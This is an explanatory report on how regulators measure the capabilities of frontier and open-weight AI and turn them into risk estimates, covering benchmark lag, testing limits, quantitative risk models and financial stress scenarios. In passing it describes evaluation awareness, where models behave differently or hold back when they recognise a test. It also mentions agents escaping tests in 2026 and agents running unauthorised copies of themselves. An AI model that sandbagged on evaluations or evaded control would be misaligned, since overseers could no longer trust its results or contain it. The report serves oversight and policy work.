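*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on open models, traces DeepSeek's low rating to the three benchmarks at the top of the table. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek and estimated the rest with item response theory (IRT). Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a different scoring method from the public rankings. If CAISI's weights apply only to the nine benchmarks in the table, these three make up half of the total. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 count for a fifth each, because they are the only benchmarks for hacking and abstract reasoning, and PortBench counts for a tenth.

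Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI tests models with simple software and a fixed budget of tokens. Programmers use much better tools, such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work with those tools. Both critics want evaluators to test each model with the tools and prompts that suit it best, but Brand thinks the real gap between open and closed models is smaller than Lambert does.

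CAISI had published some of its reasons two weeks earlier. It gave all models the same test software and controlled their token budgets to make the scores comparable. It also fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing results, and promised to describe the method more fully later.

The complaint about the three benchmarks is only partly convincing. Two of them are the ones DeepSeek was least able to prepare for, and a model that does well on public tests but badly on private ones may owe some of its public scores to practice. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. But weighting the five subjects equally is a choice, and a regulator worried about hacking would have no reason to give mathematics as much weight as cybersecurity.

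The objection to the simple software seems stronger, because an attacker would use the best tools available. Better tools would probably raise the scores of both open and closed models, but CAISI's results don't show which would gain more.

Having few models to test is also a statistical problem for item response theory (IRT). Exams usually have many students and a limited number of questions, but Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks have few models and far more tasks. CAISI had 35 models, while CTF-Archive-Diamond alone has 285 tasks. The simple version of IRT also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which fits DeepSeek V4 Pro poorly because it is ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and well behind it in hacking.

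These are reasons to treat the result with caution, but plain averages also have problems. In a report for NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that explicit statistical models make benchmarking more accurate and reliable. One advantage is that evaluators can see how difficult each item is.

### Why other estimates of the lag are shorter

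UK AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. To measure it, UK AISI gave the open-weight models 70 short tasks and looked for the closed model with the most similar score, rather than combining everything into one rating. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally take ten years' experience.

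On these tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. In "The Last Ones", a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it gives less weight to the second result. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck in a simulated network lacks hacking skill or has trouble sustaining a long plan.

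Epoch AI's figure is an average of four months across all subjects. Its index combines results from about 40 whole benchmarks, whereas CAISI works with individual tasks, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the best model then available was not significantly better.

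The estimated lag depends on what "not significantly better" means. Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Under a stricter rule that requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and its best estimate on the index is 151.6 points. Five months earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5. K2.6 had not caught up under the strict rule, but it might have under the looser one, because each score is uncertain by several points.

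The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro depend heavily on the method. The lowest comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks.

| Estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag |
|---|---|
| CAISI, five subjects | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
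| DeepSeek's own paper | 3 to 6 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2.2 months |

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models differ partly because they test different abilities. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues for this reason that a single number doesn't show which abilities open models have. The estimates also differ in which models they compare. CAISI compares models by country, while AISI and Epoch AI compare open models with closed ones, although the best Chinese models CAISI has tested were open.

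The known errors do not all bias the estimates in the same direction. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low because of the private benchmarks and because closed developers do not always release their best models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to tune them for its tests, so the lag it reports may be a little too long.

All these figures measure the age of the closed models that today's open models match. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes this from the question that interests most people, which is when open models will match today's best closed ones. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It would be safer to plan defences for a lag of four months than eight, since being ready too late is much worse than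 being ready too early.

### Testing a closed model through the public product

The first problem with testing the public product is that it refuses some tasks. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 35 of the other 50. Without its safeguards, it would solve at least 35 tasks, and as many as 85 if it could do everything it refused. The regulator cannot assume that the model would solve the refused tasks at the same rate as the others, because safeguards are meant to block the most dangerous tasks.

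Open-weight models are easier to test without the developer's help. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's short tasks, but the institute easily got past these refusals and describes its tests as largely unimpeded.

Weak elicitation can also lower a score, even when the model refuses nothing. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out a model's full ability. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to differences in instructions, test software and token budgets. If evaluators get different scores from the same model on a public benchmark, a regulator's first result on a new test is probably some way below the best possible one. Charnock and colleagues point out more generally that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which techniques they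 use.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed low rates of deception in Apollo's tests. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The problem is most obvious for propensity, but a model that held back on a test it recognised would also appear less capable than it is. Charnock and colleagues think that access to a model's written reasoning helps a tester distinguish a refusal or an apparent failure from a real limit. A public product may show only part of that reasoning or none.

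Developers can also change a closed model while keeping its name. A regulator's earlier results may then no longer apply, or may be impossible to repeat. The regulator could run new tests every month, but small changes are hard to detect. If a model solves 60% of tasks and a regulator gives it 200 new ones each month, the results from two months can easily differ by up to ten percentage points by chance. An open-weight model stays the same if the regulator runs a copy on its own computers.

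Experiments support the view that testers who see only a model's outputs miss risks. In 2025 tests by Che and colleagues, cited by Charnock and colleagues, testers who could see or change what happens inside a model got more robust results than those who could only send prompts. Charnock and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Casper (one of their co-authors) and colleagues for the argument that output-only methods are unreliable at finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular input.

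Testing through a customer's filtered interface can understate what a model can do, probably by a different amount for each model, so a regulator cannot correct a score by adding a fixed amount. The regulator could roughly estimate the gap by testing an open-weight model twice, first through a similar interface and then with full access. The gap might be larger for a closed model with stronger safeguards.

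### What a success or a failure proves

A success on a fair test proves that a model can do the task. Kimi K3 completed the attack in "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, so it can finish the task, but ten attempts are too few to estimate closely how often it would. The result is consistent with a success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At a success rate of one in ten, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that a run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 22 runs at that price would cost about $1,000.

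Failures prove much less than successes. K3 did not gain full control of the target on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. If those flaws were a random sample of all similar ones, its real success rate could still be as high as 7%. That figure applies only to K3 as the testers used it, and someone might get more out of it with better tools, a larger budget or retraining.

An outside test, like any capability test, gives a lower bound on what a model can do. With an open-weight model, a regulator can raise that bound by retraining the model and improving the tools until further effort stops helping. It then has some evidence of the model's upper limit, although a new technique could still show that the limit is higher. A regulator cannot estimate a closed model's limit this way, because it cannot tell whether the results stopped improving because of the model or its safeguards.

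Even the lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the target, so a model that completes it might fail against a well-protected company. A model may also score high on a public benchmark partly because it was trained on the questions, so it could do worse on new ones.

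## How is a model's capability turned into an estimate of harm?

Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. A regulator can't tell from that result alone how many real companies will lose money because of the model, or how much they will lose. The regulator also needs a risk model, which is a chain of steps from a model's capability to a harm, with a probability or a quantity at each step.

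Aviation and nuclear regulators have used quantitative risk models for decades, and SaferAI, a research organisation in Paris, has adapted them to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI companies mostly set thresholds for capability instead, and add safeguards when a model's test results pass them. Without a measurement of the risk itself, nobody can say how much these safeguards have reduced it.

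### Building the chain

Modellers using SaferAI's method first choose which combinations of attacker, target and means of attack to study. Five levels of attacker (from amateurs to the best-equipped state agencies), ten kinds of target and eight kinds of attack would already make 400 combinations, so they pick a few that together represent as much of the risk as possible.

Take criminal groups that attack mid-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. All the numbers in this example are invented. SaferAI breaks this kind of harm into four factors:

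Annual harm = groups × attempts per group × probability of success × loss per success

The next step is to estimate a baseline, the harm that would occur with little or no use of AI. Suppose 200 groups each make 5 attempts a year, 4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The baseline is $80 million a year. SaferAI takes its baselines from reports on criminal activity, past cases and expert review. Baselines will get harder to estimate as criminals adopt AI, because the only data unaffected by AI will come from the years before they did.

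The 4% is itself the product of several steps, since an attack fails if any of them fails. SaferAI takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or running malicious code. A shorter version might look like this:

| Step | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 20% | 25% |
| Spreading through it | 50% | 60% |
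| Locking the files and getting paid | 40% | 40% |
| Whole attack | 4% | 6% |

The model modestly improves two of the steps, but the success rate of the whole attack rises by half. The added harm is 200 × 5 × 2% × $2 million = $40 million a year.

The table also shows that even if the model made the first two steps certain, the attack would succeed only 40% of the time, because the later steps can still fail. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose work Murray and Barrett's paper summarises, look for such bottlenecks directly. They drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI, asked experts which steps take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need.

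In the example, the model affects only the probability of success, but it could change the other factors too. If it also saved the criminals enough time to make six attempts a year instead of five, total harm would be $144 million and the added harm would be $64 million. A regulator that looked only at success rates would miss more than a third of the added harm.

### Adding the uncertainty

Nobody knows any of the four factors exactly. Suppose that the regulator is 90% sure that the true value of each one lies between a third of its estimate and three times its estimate. (For success, this applies to the two-point rise.) If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The uncertainty in the product then grows with the square root of the number of factors:

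Uncertainty of the product = 3^√4 = 9

The added harm is therefore between about $4.4 million and $360 million a year.

Modellers usually get this range from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each of the four factors from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. With bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, the added harm in this example would exceed $100 million in about a quarter of the draws and $1 billion in just under 1%. The average would be about $98 million, more than double the $40 million from multiplying the central estimates, because a few draws with very large harms raise it. A regulator that only multiplies central estimates will therefore tend to underestimate the expected harm.

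The errors may not be independent, though. A model that makes attacks much easier will probably also attract more groups, so someone who underestimates one factor may underestimate the other. If all four estimates were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the final estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3⁴ = 81. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) represents each of its scenarios as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect the factors that affect one another. The computer can then draw a higher number of groups whenever it has drawn an easier attack, if someone has estimated how strong the connection is.

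Internal data would help with some of the factors more than others:

| Factor | Would the developer's data narrow it? |
|---|---|
| Number of groups | A little. The developer can count suspicious accounts on its own service, but police and security agencies know more about the groups behind them. |
| Attempts per group | Partly. Usage logs can show attacks that criminals prepare with the developer's service, but not those they prepare with other models. |
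| Rise in success | Mostly. Unpublished tests show what the model can do without safeguards and how often the safeguards fail. |
| Loss per success | No. Victims, insurers and police have this evidence. |

If internal data fixed the number of attempts and the rise in success exactly, the uncertainty would fall from a factor of 9 to 3^√2, or about 4.7, giving a range of about $8.5 million to $190 million. Real data would never be exact, but cutting the uncertainty in each of those two quantities from a factor of 3 to 1.5 would still achieve most of the improvement, reducing the total to a factor of about 5.2.

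A regulator would also reduce the uncertainty to 4.7 if it used police and insurance records to determine the other two factors, the number of groups and the loss per attack. This would require nothing from the developer. It may be the better approach for an open-weight model, since the developer has no logs of what criminals do with their own copies.

### What SaferAI's models found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, including ransomware and infrastructure disruption, and linked each one to scores on two public hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts estimated how each factor in an attack model would change if criminals had an AI model with a given score. Later users can then enter a new AI model's score to get an estimate of the harm.

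A regulator can use this kind of risk model without internal data. CAISI, for example, tested Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 on Cybench itself and could enter their scores. If safeguards or weak tools made a score too low, the estimate of harm would also be too low.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm above the baseline. The estimated harm rose significantly further when the modellers assumed an AI that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase, and neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently benefited more. AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though the effect varied a lot within each of these.

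A risk model based on benchmarks stays useful only until AI systems can solve all the tasks. After that, a better system gets the same score and therefore the same estimate of harm, so the modellers have to choose harder tests and ask the experts again.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the modellers used large language models (LLMs) to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The modellers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. It seems reasonable to treat the findings as hypotheses about where AI helps attackers, and to use the method without the numbers.

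### How to ask experts for numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements where data are missing. It is unrelated to elicitation in model testing. SaferAI follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others think.

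SaferAI asks each expert for a most likely value and a range. For example, an expert might estimate that 6% of attacks would succeed with the AI's help, and be 90% sure that the figure is between 4% and 12%. For the scenario that humans assessed, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their main disagreements with a facilitator, and then estimated again. Answering before the discussion makes experts less likely to copy the most senior person in the room.

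The organisers can check whether an expert's ranges are reliable by asking questions with known answers, such as how many ransomware attacks police recorded in a past year. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 of them should contain the right answer. An expert whose ranges contain only 10 is overconfident, and the organisers can give that person's estimates less weight. Suppose a well-calibrated expert estimates a success rate of 6% and an overconfident one estimates 10%. The plain average is 8%, but it falls to 7% if the first expert's estimate counts three times as much.

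This works only if skill at the test questions carries over to the real ones. Someone who knows past ransomware figures well may be no better than others at predicting how AI will change them, and few questions about AI's effects have known answers, which test questions need.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the experts expect 10 extra attacks a year and the other half expect 1,000, the average is 505, which none of them expects. SaferAI therefore runs the simulation on each expert's estimates separately and pools the results, so both groups of answers remain visible.

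The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This makes sense because quantities like these have no obvious upper limit, unlike probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. The experts also disagreed more when the AI was more capable. If the three quantities in the ransomware example were uncertain by a factor of 5 instead of 3, the total uncertainty would rise from a factor of 9 to 20. The experts also varied widely in how uncertain they were about their own estimates, so the width of a range may depend on an expert's temperament as well as the evidence.

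### Who should the experts be?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about these methods, considers specialists in the field, people with a record of good forecasting, and LLMs that simulate experts as sources of estimates. Few specialists know both AI and, say, biological weapons, and their time is expensive. Participants doubted that general forecasting skill would be enough for such technical and unfamiliar questions. They thought simulated experts could help if put through the same structured rounds as humans.

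Evidence on simulated experts is mixed. In SaferAI's study, the simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but they often predicted much smaller increases in quantities, and therefore less total harm. The gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts were also more certain than the humans, especially about the most capable AI.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared panels of five LLM-simulated experts with SaferAI's human panels and again found good agreement on probabilities but not on the number of attackers or attempts. The size of the gap depended on the LLM. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases in the scenarios with more capable AI, while the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were closer to the human estimates. A regulator could therefore change its estimate by switching to another company's model. It would also be relying on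 AI developers to judge the risks of AI, which it presumably wanted to avoid.

Simulated experts agree with each other much more than human experts do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that LLMs gave an average probability of 10.2%, with 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The LLMs' closer agreement doesn't make their estimates right, since they may agree only because they learned from similar text, and nobody can check either group's answers against the outcome.

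A regulator using the mean of the researchers' estimates would assume a risk three times as high as a regulator using the median, although both rely on the same survey.

Larger panels can cover more kinds of risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability that various harms from AI would reach each level of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years under two scenarios. They also rated how vulnerable 14 industries were. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. A survey this broad can help a regulator choose which risks to model, but deciding about one new AI model requires questions about that model's abilities.

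There is little direct evidence of how accurately experts estimate harm from AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data on harms firmly linked to AI. Incident records may eventually provide some of this data, at least for common crimes such as fraud and ransomware.

### Harms that have never happened

Biological weapons are harder to model than ransomware because there are so few attacks to count. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that the absence of attacks still puts an upper bound on the risk. That bound can be very weak. If no attack of a certain kind has happened in 50 years, and the annual risk was constant, that risk could still be as high as 5.8% (at the usual 95% confidence level). If AI has changed the risk and only the last three years count, the annual risk could be as high as 63%. A few years without an attack after the release of a dangerous model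 would therefore be very weak evidence that the risk is low.

Experts can instead estimate how much a particular finding would change the risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe work by Righetti, and by Halstead and Righetti, that assumes AI has increased the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, then estimates how much more likely this would make an epidemic started by a lone attacker. The regulator can commission an experiment to test this assumption, and already has an estimate of how much the risk would increase if it were true.

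The same approach can estimate how much risk safeguards remove. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts put the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.1% without AI, 0.3% with a capable model and 0.15% with the same model behind strong safeguards. The model adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, and the safeguards remove 0.15 of them, or three-quarters. The estimate with safeguards depends on how well the experts expect the safeguards to work, and the developer has the best evidence about that.

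With so little data, a rough scale may reflect the uncertainty better than a single percentage. Wisakanto and colleagues' method, which Murray and Barrett's paper also describes, places risks in bands that each span orders of magnitude. It breaks the probability of harm into the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The structure is similar to SaferAI's but has fewer steps, and SaferAI's researchers think the method could leave modellers with too many scenarios to choose from.

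There is even less historical evidence about loss of control, where an AI acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Ziosi and colleagues add that some harms, such as discrimination and violations of human rights, are hard to estimate clearly, even in words. SaferAI doesn't claim that its method works for harms that build up gradually through society, such as disruption of the labour market. Where nobody can defend a probability, a public body can assume the event happens and examine the consequences.

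### What public bodies have commissioned

The EU AI Office has hired outside help to build its risk models. According to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025), the Commission opened a €9 million tender in May 2025. A procurement adviser's forum post, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the budget of each of the six lots:

| Lot | Budget |
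|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, requires the contractors for the five kinds of risk to hold workshops with the AI Office. Each series of workshops should produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, which guide the choice of tests. The contractors also develop tests that only the Commission can see, write a standard procedure for assessing risk, and brief the office regularly on new models and incidents. They carry out more complex studies for the office when needed, including experiments on how much an AI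 helps people do something dangerous.

If the AI Office starts with a risk model, it can identify which step is both important and uncertain, and design a test for it. A regulator that starts with existing benchmarks may learn a lot about a step that hardly affects the estimate of harm.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and three other organisations are subcontractors. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work. If the contract is worth the full budget, the six organisations will share €600,000 a year. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for the lot on manipulation, where it will try to make models misbehave.

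The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks, with partners that include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) says the project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis probably has the hardest task, because sociotechnical risks include the harms least suited to estimation with a chain of probabilities.

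The AI Office gained its powers over developers in August 2026, more than two years before these contracts end, so it may have to make its first decisions with unfinished risk models. The tasks that FAR.AI and Technopolis have announced do not include publishing their risk models.

The UK's AISI has paid for a review of its own methods. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), a contract notice from AISI's parent department, shows that SaferAI received the contract, worth about £63,500, in October 2025 without competition. The reason given was "absence of competition for technical reasons".

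SaferAI wrote the most detailed public models of AI-assisted cyberattack, reviews the British institute's methods, and helps build a risk model for the European regulator. It has all three roles probably because few people do this work. But if its method has a flaw, both public bodies could make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

### Are such numbers falsely precise?

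Critics object that a figure such as $40 million looks like a measurement when it is based on a series of guesses. An official may include it in a briefing without the range of $4.4 million to $360 million, and a minister may then treat it as a fact. Ziosi and colleagues think numbers are especially likely to mislead when officials use them to compare different kinds of risk or to divide a budget.

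SaferAI replies that using numbers makes assumptions visible. Suppose one official estimates the added harm from ransomware at $40 million a year and another at $160 million. If both have written down their four factors, they may find that they disagree only on the number of attempts, which one puts at 5 per group and the other at 20. They then know what data to look for. If one had called the risk "moderate" and the other "high", they might not have known whether they disagreed.

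Later data can also show that a numerical estimate is wrong, which helps people improve it. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the following year's figures show no change, the modelers have to explain why. This test works well for large effects on common crimes. It is much less useful in the ransomware example, where losses rise from $80 million to $120 million, because a change of that size could easily have other causes. For a biological attack, the data needed for the test might not exist for decades.

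The two sides disagree most clearly about comparisons. Murray, Barrett and colleagues count it as an advantage of numbers that they let people compare one AI risk with another, or with risks in other industries. Both sides have a point, because the reliability of a comparison depends on which factors the two estimates share. If one AI model raises the success rate of ransomware attacks from 4% to 6% and another raises it from 4% to 5%, the second adds half as much harm, however many groups are attacking and whatever each attack costs. The regulator can be wrong tenfold about the number of groups or the cost of an attack and still rank the two models correctly. Estimates for ransomware and a deliberate epidemic share no factors that would cancel out, so a comparison between them keeps all the uncertainty in both.

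Risk models are most reliable for comparing similar AI models, or the same model with and without a safeguard. They are less reliable for estimating total harm, because a regulator that adds up the scenarios it has modelled will miss the others and may count the same victims twice where scenarios overlap.

Putting numbers on a risk can help people find faulty assumptions, but only if they can see the model. Other researchers can challenge SaferAI's cyber models because SaferAI published them. If the AI Office keeps its models confidential, perhaps for good security reasons, only its staff and contractors can find the mistakes.

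## How do public bodies use scenarios, simulations and stress tests?

A central bank could assume that an AI-aided attack has stopped card payments across the country for three days, then ask how many people could not buy food and how quickly each bank could restore its systems. The answers depend on banks, shops and cash machines, which the central bank can learn about without asking AI companies for information. Developers do, however, hold much of the evidence it would need to estimate how likely such an attack is.

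Choosing which event to assume still requires some knowledge of AI, but much less than estimating the event's probability would, because a scenario only has to be believable.

### Describing several possible futures

In October 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, published five scenarios for AI in 2030. It worked with outside experts to identify five important questions that nobody could answer with confidence: how capable AI would become, who would own and control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. Each scenario combines different answers to these questions.

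| Scenario | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Highly capable open models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate jobs with capable but fairly narrow systems, and the public objects |
| AI "Wild West" | Many different groups run moderately capable systems, and tools made for crime spread |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very general systems become part of daily life, and one may be too capable for anyone to test fully |
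| AI Disappoints | Capabilities improve only a little, and investors look elsewhere |

The office did not say how likely each scenario was. Even if each of the five questions had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and five scenarios could cover only five of them. The actual future was always likely to combine elements of several scenarios.

As of late 2026, the "AI Disappoints" scenario looks furthest from events, at least on capability. Accidents like those in "Unpredictable Advanced AI" have begun, but the agents that escaped from tests in the summer ran on closed models rather than the open ones in the scenario. There are also signs of the "Knife Edge" problem, as testers are running out of tasks that are hard enough. The longest task in one of AISI's sets of hacking tests would take a human expert 12 hours, while METR estimates that the best models can complete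 16-hour software tasks half the time.

A regulator can use scenarios like these to test a policy without deciding which scenario is most likely. A rule that relies on a developer withdrawing a dangerous model might work in "Knife Edge", where a few companies control the best systems. It would fail in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

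### Scoring a reasonable worst case

For each risk in the UK's National Risk Register, officials describe a reasonable worst case, the worst version of an event that they still consider plausible. They score its impact from 1 to 5, using measures such as deaths and economic cost, and its likelihood from 1 (a chance below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%). The likelihood is the chance of the event happening at least once in five years for accidents and natural hazards, but in only two years for attacks, because attackers' plans and abilities change faster.

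AI does not fit this scheme well. The 2023 register treated it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually does damage, rather than as an event with a score. In 2025 the government began to publish its analysis of chronic risks separately. The register scores cyberattacks on particular systems, such as the electricity network, and an attack that used AI would presumably be included in that category.

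Scoring likelihood in wide bands can hide AI's effect on a risk. One band runs from 5% to 25%, so the score would not change if AI doubled the chance of an attack from 6% to 12%, but a rise from 4% to 6% would move the attack up a band. To show what AI adds to a risk, a government would therefore need to publish the estimates behind the scores. Those estimates would depend partly on developers' evidence.

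### Rehearsing an incident

In a tabletop exercise, officials and company representatives talk through an invented emergency as if it were happening. An organiser gives them new information every few minutes, and they say what they would do and whom they would call. The exercise can reveal problems that no test of a model would, such as two agencies each expecting the other to take charge, or nobody having an emergency contact at the AI company.

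The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two exercises with AI companies in 2024. It used the lessons to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and government should share information about attacks on AI systems and other AI-related security incidents.

British financial authorities have held or planned similar exercises. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes an October 2026 simulation in which the industry worked through the failure of a global cloud provider. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England runs jointly with the trade body UK Finance, organised the simulation. Another exercise, scheduled for December, will examine how the authorities would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once.

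The October exercise was useful even without an AI attack in its scenario, because a bank that loses its cloud provider has to keep serving customers whether the cause is an AI agent, a criminal or a bad software update.

### The Bank of England's three scenarios

In early 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that oversees financial policy, accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter dated April 1, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She wrote that the Bank was already studying various ways AI could affect the economy and financial markets, and was adding AI to its tests of cyber resilience. CMORG had also published two "severe but plausible" scenarios, in which attackers use new AI tools,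 that firms could use in their own tests.

Breeden judged that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system as a whole, but warned that the risks could grow rapidly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six days after the date on her letter.

By July 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had concluded that progress in frontier AI significantly increased the risk to financial stability. In that month's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee said that whether attackers or defenders gained more would depend on how much further the models improve, how quickly attackers get hold of them, and how quickly firms get better at fixing their software. It then described three scenarios.

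| Scenario | AI's hacking ability | Firms' response | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | No rapid improvement, and slow spread to attackers | Major firms and suppliers fix flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant patching, and dependence on a few AI companies |
| Middle case | Further improvement, but no reliable attacks on well-defended targets without human help | Large firms adapt, but many smaller ones lag | A failure at a shared supplier affects several firms at once |
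| Worst case | Rapid improvement, and quick spread through leaks or open-weight models | Firms adapt too slowly | Attackers use the same flaws against many firms at once |

Firms are keeping up if their backlog of known but unfixed flaws isn't growing. Suppose a bank learns of 1,000 flaws a month and fixes 1,000. If AI triples the number it learns of and the bank only doubles its fixes, the backlog will grow by 12,000 flaws in a year.

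Fixing software faster is also risky, because a hurried repair can break something else. If one fix in 500 causes an outage, a bank that goes from 1,000 fixes a month to 3,000 can expect six outages a month instead of two. The committee expects much faster and more frequent patching in all three scenarios, and therefore more errors, even without an attack.

The Bank attached no probabilities to the scenarios. It can ask firms directly how quickly they fix their software, but developers hold much of the evidence about the other two factors. The Bank can therefore work out how each scenario would affect banks much more easily than it can tell which one will occur.

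The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that since July AI agents have become more sophisticated and open-weight models more capable, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, especially when many act together. The Bank now considers cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

### What the Bank's claims rest on

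The Bank's conclusions about AI draw on several kinds of evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The best models can complete long attacks on small, undefended networks | AISI's tests |
| Open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind closed ones | AISI's research |
| The best AI agents cannot yet robustly run unauthorised copies of themselves | METR's study of agents that AI companies use internally |
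| AI can find large numbers of software flaws | Figures from Anthropic, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks |
| Most financial firms expect AI's hacking abilities to affect their risks | A survey of the firms |
| How well particular banks have prepared | Confidential supervisory data |
| More patching will cause more errors in every scenario | The committee's judgement |
| The models' present limits may soon disappear | The committee's judgement, from the recent pace of progress |

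The Bank relies heavily on AISI for evidence of the models' hacking ability, because AISI had direct access to models such as Mythos Preview. The Bank acknowledges that AISI's tests may not have brought out the models' full ability, and that the test networks had no active defenders. The first limitation would lead to underestimating the danger and the second to overestimating it, and nobody has measured how far they cancel out.

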